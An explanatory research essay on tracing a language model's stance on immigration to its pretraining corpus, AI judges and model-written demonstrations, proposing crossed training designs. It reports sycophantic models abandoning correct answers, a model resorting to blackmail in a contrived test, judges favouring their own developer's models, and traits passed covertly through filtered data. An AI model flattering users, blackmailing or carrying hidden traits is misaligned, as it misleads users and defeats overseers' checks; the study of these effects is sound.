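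Models can make the same mistakes without having trained on the same text, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between general language models and purpose-built judges. Its list of possible causes includes shared training and overly literal reading of the instructions, but its data aren't enough to distinguish between the causes.

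Shared errors affect grading, whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge marked a wrong answer as right if it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. A judge that shares a trained model's lean on immigration might similarly score that model's slanted answers as balanced.

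### Older models in a new model's training data

Olmo 3 shows how often one training process can use the same few outside models. The table covers the chat version. Ettinger and colleagues started its supervised fine-tuning from the reasoning version, so it also learned from the reasoning version's training demonstrations.

| Stage | Alibaba's Qwen models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing web pages | | Conversations with ChatGPT served as examples of good text |
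| Second pretraining stage | Wrote or rewrote at least 12% of the tokens | Wrote or rewrote at least 7% |
| Demonstrations | QwQ-32B wrote many of the reasoning examples | GPT-4.1 wrote many of the chat examples |
| Preference pairs | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B wrote many of the answers | GPT-4.1 judged other pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B judged general chat | |

Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages for Olmo 3's training data, using chatbot conversations among its positive examples. They discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Older chatbots may therefore have had an easily missed influence on which human-written pages the model learned from.

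The second pretraining stage makes pretraining harder to distinguish from post-training, because about 6% of its 100 billion tokens are instruction data, including demonstrations from an earlier model, and another 8% are worked-out reasoning. Most of the text by Qwen and OpenAI models is mathematics, quiz questions or reasoning, so it probably contains few opinions on immigration. As with Qwen2.5, anyone comparing the base and chat versions would attribute any such opinions to pretraining.

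AI-written text also reaches training corpora through the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was near zero before 2022, and the paper's growth rates imply about 11% at the start of 2025. The share ranged from 11.6% on the sites whose links made them most central to 27.5% on the least central. A developer's filters could make the share in a training corpus higher or lower than on the web.

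The left lean of pretraining corpora predates chatbots, though chatbots may have strengthened it in newer corpora. The Pile dates from 2020, before chatbots could have written much of it, and left-leaning documents already outnumbered right-leaning ones in it.

Older models can also pass on a trait through preference pairs that never show it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Olmo 3 7B did this 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The researchers found only 11 examples in the preference data where a user corrected a fact, and none where the model wrongly gave in.

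The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers in many of the pairs, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. After DPO on those pairs alone, the trained model gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the gap in ability may explain part of the effect. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with the activation method that had worked for harmful compliance made little difference.

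The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged also made the model more sycophantic, though by less. Blank and colleagues suggest that a judge looking for quality will tend to pick answers by larger models, which are also more sycophantic. Researchers who swap judges could attribute this effect to the judge, even though the trait came from the models that wrote the answers.

### Why filtering demonstrations often fails

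If demonstrations pass on an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to remove the ones that show it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that this often fails, and tried to find out why. The team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after supervised fine-tuning and Olmo 3 lacks:

- negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong
- date confusion, meaning doubt that the year is really 2026
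- blackmail in a contrived test scenario

The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, using either Olmo 3's original answers or new ones written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not with Olmo 3's. Across the three new sets of answers, the fine-tuned model's scores on these two traits broadly followed those of the model that wrote the answers. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

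The next table gives the team's seven hypotheses and how well each fits the results.

| Why the trait might survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter and teach the stronger trait | Still possible for date confusion and blackmail |
| Subliminal learning: text without any sign of the trait carries it | The team counts the results against this because teacher and student started from different weights |
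| Some examples teach the model that it is Gemini, so it acts like the Gemini it read about in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining examples still suggest an assistant with the trait | Still possible; date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers, which is mild support |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion, but not the main cause of the other two |
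| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, which changed with the answers |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, so any demonstrations would bring it out | Contradicted for date confusion and blackmail, which other answers removed |

The team then replaced the answers to small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo 3's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced date confusion, and using Olmo 3's answers for only those prompts removed it. Swapping the answers to the 540 role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team started with Gemini's answers to all the prompts and dropped these groups, both traits remained almost unchanged.

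This is a serious problem for methods that estimate the effect of removing an example, because they would rate the date prompts as unimportant even though different answers to those prompts would have removed the trait. A developer who deletes all demonstrations about immigration might likewise see no change and wrongly conclude that the older model's answers did not contribute to the lean. Having a different model answer the same prompts would be a better test. The team calls its results preliminary, and none of the three traits is a political value.

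### Traits in text that doesn't show them

Subliminal learning makes attribution especially hard because nobody can find the transmitted trait by reading the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out any references to the animal. A student model fine-tuned on the lists came to prefer the same animal, but not when the teacher and student had started from different base models.

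Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer between different models is possible, which weakens Google DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning. They fine-tuned students many times, under different settings, on numbers generated by a model with a given preference, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from a model without it. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia models.

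| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is much weaker, but a developer can't rule it out just because a model from another family wrote the demonstrations. The signal can also be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and the Pythia students still picked up 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the original numbers. In Kim and Choi's experiments, where the student saw only scores, each animal in a judge's instructions led to a slight preference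 for larger or smaller numbers.

A failed transfer to one student also doesn't rule out the teacher as a source, because some Pythia checkpoints passed on a preference well but were poor at acquiring one. However, most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged their ability to model language. In the closest political evidence, from Liu and colleagues, student models picked up only a small part of their teachers' leanings from unrelated tasks.

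### Four models that fit every explanation

An example with invented numbers shows why comparing more released models may not help. Suppose researchers measure how far each model's corpus, judge and demonstrations lean towards supporting immigration, on a common scale where 0 is neutral.

| Model | Corpus | Judge | Demonstrations | Log-odds of support | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
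| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% |

Assume that the sources add up:

log-odds of support = a × corpus + b × judge + d × demonstrations

Setting a to 2 and the other weights to 0 fits all four models perfectly, and so does setting b to 2 and the others to 0. The stance could therefore come entirely from the corpus or entirely from the judge. Any three weights that add up to 2 fit equally well. Adding a hundred more models wouldn't narrow this down if the three sources lean equally in each one.

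Model 5 would separate the corpus's influence from the judge's, because it combines model 1's corpus and demonstrations with model 4's judge. Model 6 instead combines model 1's corpus and judge with model 4's demonstrations.

| Explanation | Predicted support, model 5 | Predicted support, model 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All corpus | 55% | 55% |
| All judge | 69% | 55% |
| All demonstrations | 55% | 69% |
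| Equal weights | 60% | 60% |

If model 5 supports immigration in 55% of its answers, the judge has no effect, but the effects of the corpus and the demonstrations still can't be told apart. Testing model 6 then separates them. Both models can start from model 1's base, so neither needs new pretraining.

In practice, the sources won't be perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation is almost as bad. If the corpus and judge leans have a correlation of 0.95 across models, researchers need about ten times as many models to estimate either effect as precisely as with uncorrelated leans. Corpora pose another problem because they all lean in much the same way. That shared lean could explain most of what two models have in common, but it varies too little to explain why they differ.

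### A crossed design

A crossed design creates the missing combinations deliberately. Suppose researchers have three base models for the policy, three starting models for the judge, three pools of raters and two sets of demonstrations. Every combination requires

3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54

finished models, or 162 with three random seeds each. Many of the parts are reusable. One set of seeds needs only six supervised fine-tuning runs (three bases times two demonstration sets) and nine reward models (three starting models times three rater pools).

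The options must differ in the value under study, so researchers should measure that value in each option before training. For example, two demonstration sets written by different chatbots may take nearly the same stance on immigration. It would be better to use one set written by people and one by a chatbot, or two sets that answer the same prompts with opposite stances. At least one base model should be trained on text collected before 2022. Ideally, the three base models would share an architecture and training procedure and differ only in their pretraining text.

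Some interactions matter more than others:

- **Policy base and judge.** A judge from a different starting point can train the policy badly, as *RewardBench 2* found. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Researchers should therefore keep the prompts the same and measure answer quality alongside stance.
- **Demonstrations and judge.** Demonstrations that teach a model to avoid taking sides can weaken the judge's effect, as may have happened after WildChat in Bhatia and colleagues' PPO runs.
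- **Judge and raters.** The same comparisons can erase one starting model's preferences and leave another's in place.

Fully crossing model families would also require pairing reward models with policies that use different tokenizers, which is complicated to implement. For this reason, all 17 reward models in the PPO experiments of *RewardBench 2* use the same tokenizer as the policy.

Cheaper designs give up some information:

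| Design | Models before repeated seeds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 54 | Cost |
| A balanced third of the combinations | 18 | Part of the interaction between policy base and judge looks like an effect of the raters |
| Two options per source, half of the 16 combinations | 8 | Some interactions are indistinguishable from each other |
| One starting combination, changing one source at a time | 8 | Shows no interactions |

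The half design with two options per source is probably the best choice on a small budget. It estimates each source's effect by comparing four models with four others. Changing one source at a time compares only one model with another, and it would miss a lean that the judge and the demonstrations could each produce alone.

Itzhak and colleagues checked their results on versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned on the same two datasets, Tulu 2 and ShareGPT. As in their main experiment, which used Tulu 2 and Flan, the models' cognitive biases grouped more by base model than by tuning data. But Tulu 2 includes samples of both ShareGPT and Flan, so the two datasets in each experiment overlapped. This may have made the tuning data look less important than it is.

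### What open models make possible

Of the three model families that Ceron and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3 has open data and checkpoints for every stage. Researchers could start from its checkpoint before the second pretraining stage, rerun that stage with ordinary web pages in place of the instruction data and model-written text, and give both versions the same post-training. The second stage is less than 2% as long as the first, so this would take far less compute than pretraining again. Comparing the two finished models would show how much of the lean came from this late material.

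Even open models share origins. Olmo 3 has seven datasets in common with Marin 8B, seven with SmolLM3 and two large ones with Apertus 8B, so agreement among these models isn't independent evidence. Released models can also be mislabeled. Tang and colleagues found that a set of Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights did not use different random seeds for them, so the team had to train its own models to test whether starting weights mattered.

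Outsiders can't replace a closed model's judge, demonstrations or corpus. They can only compare the finished model with other companies' models, which differ in all of these at once and may still have similar value profiles. The developer has the checkpoints and the data, so it could run the eight-model design itself.
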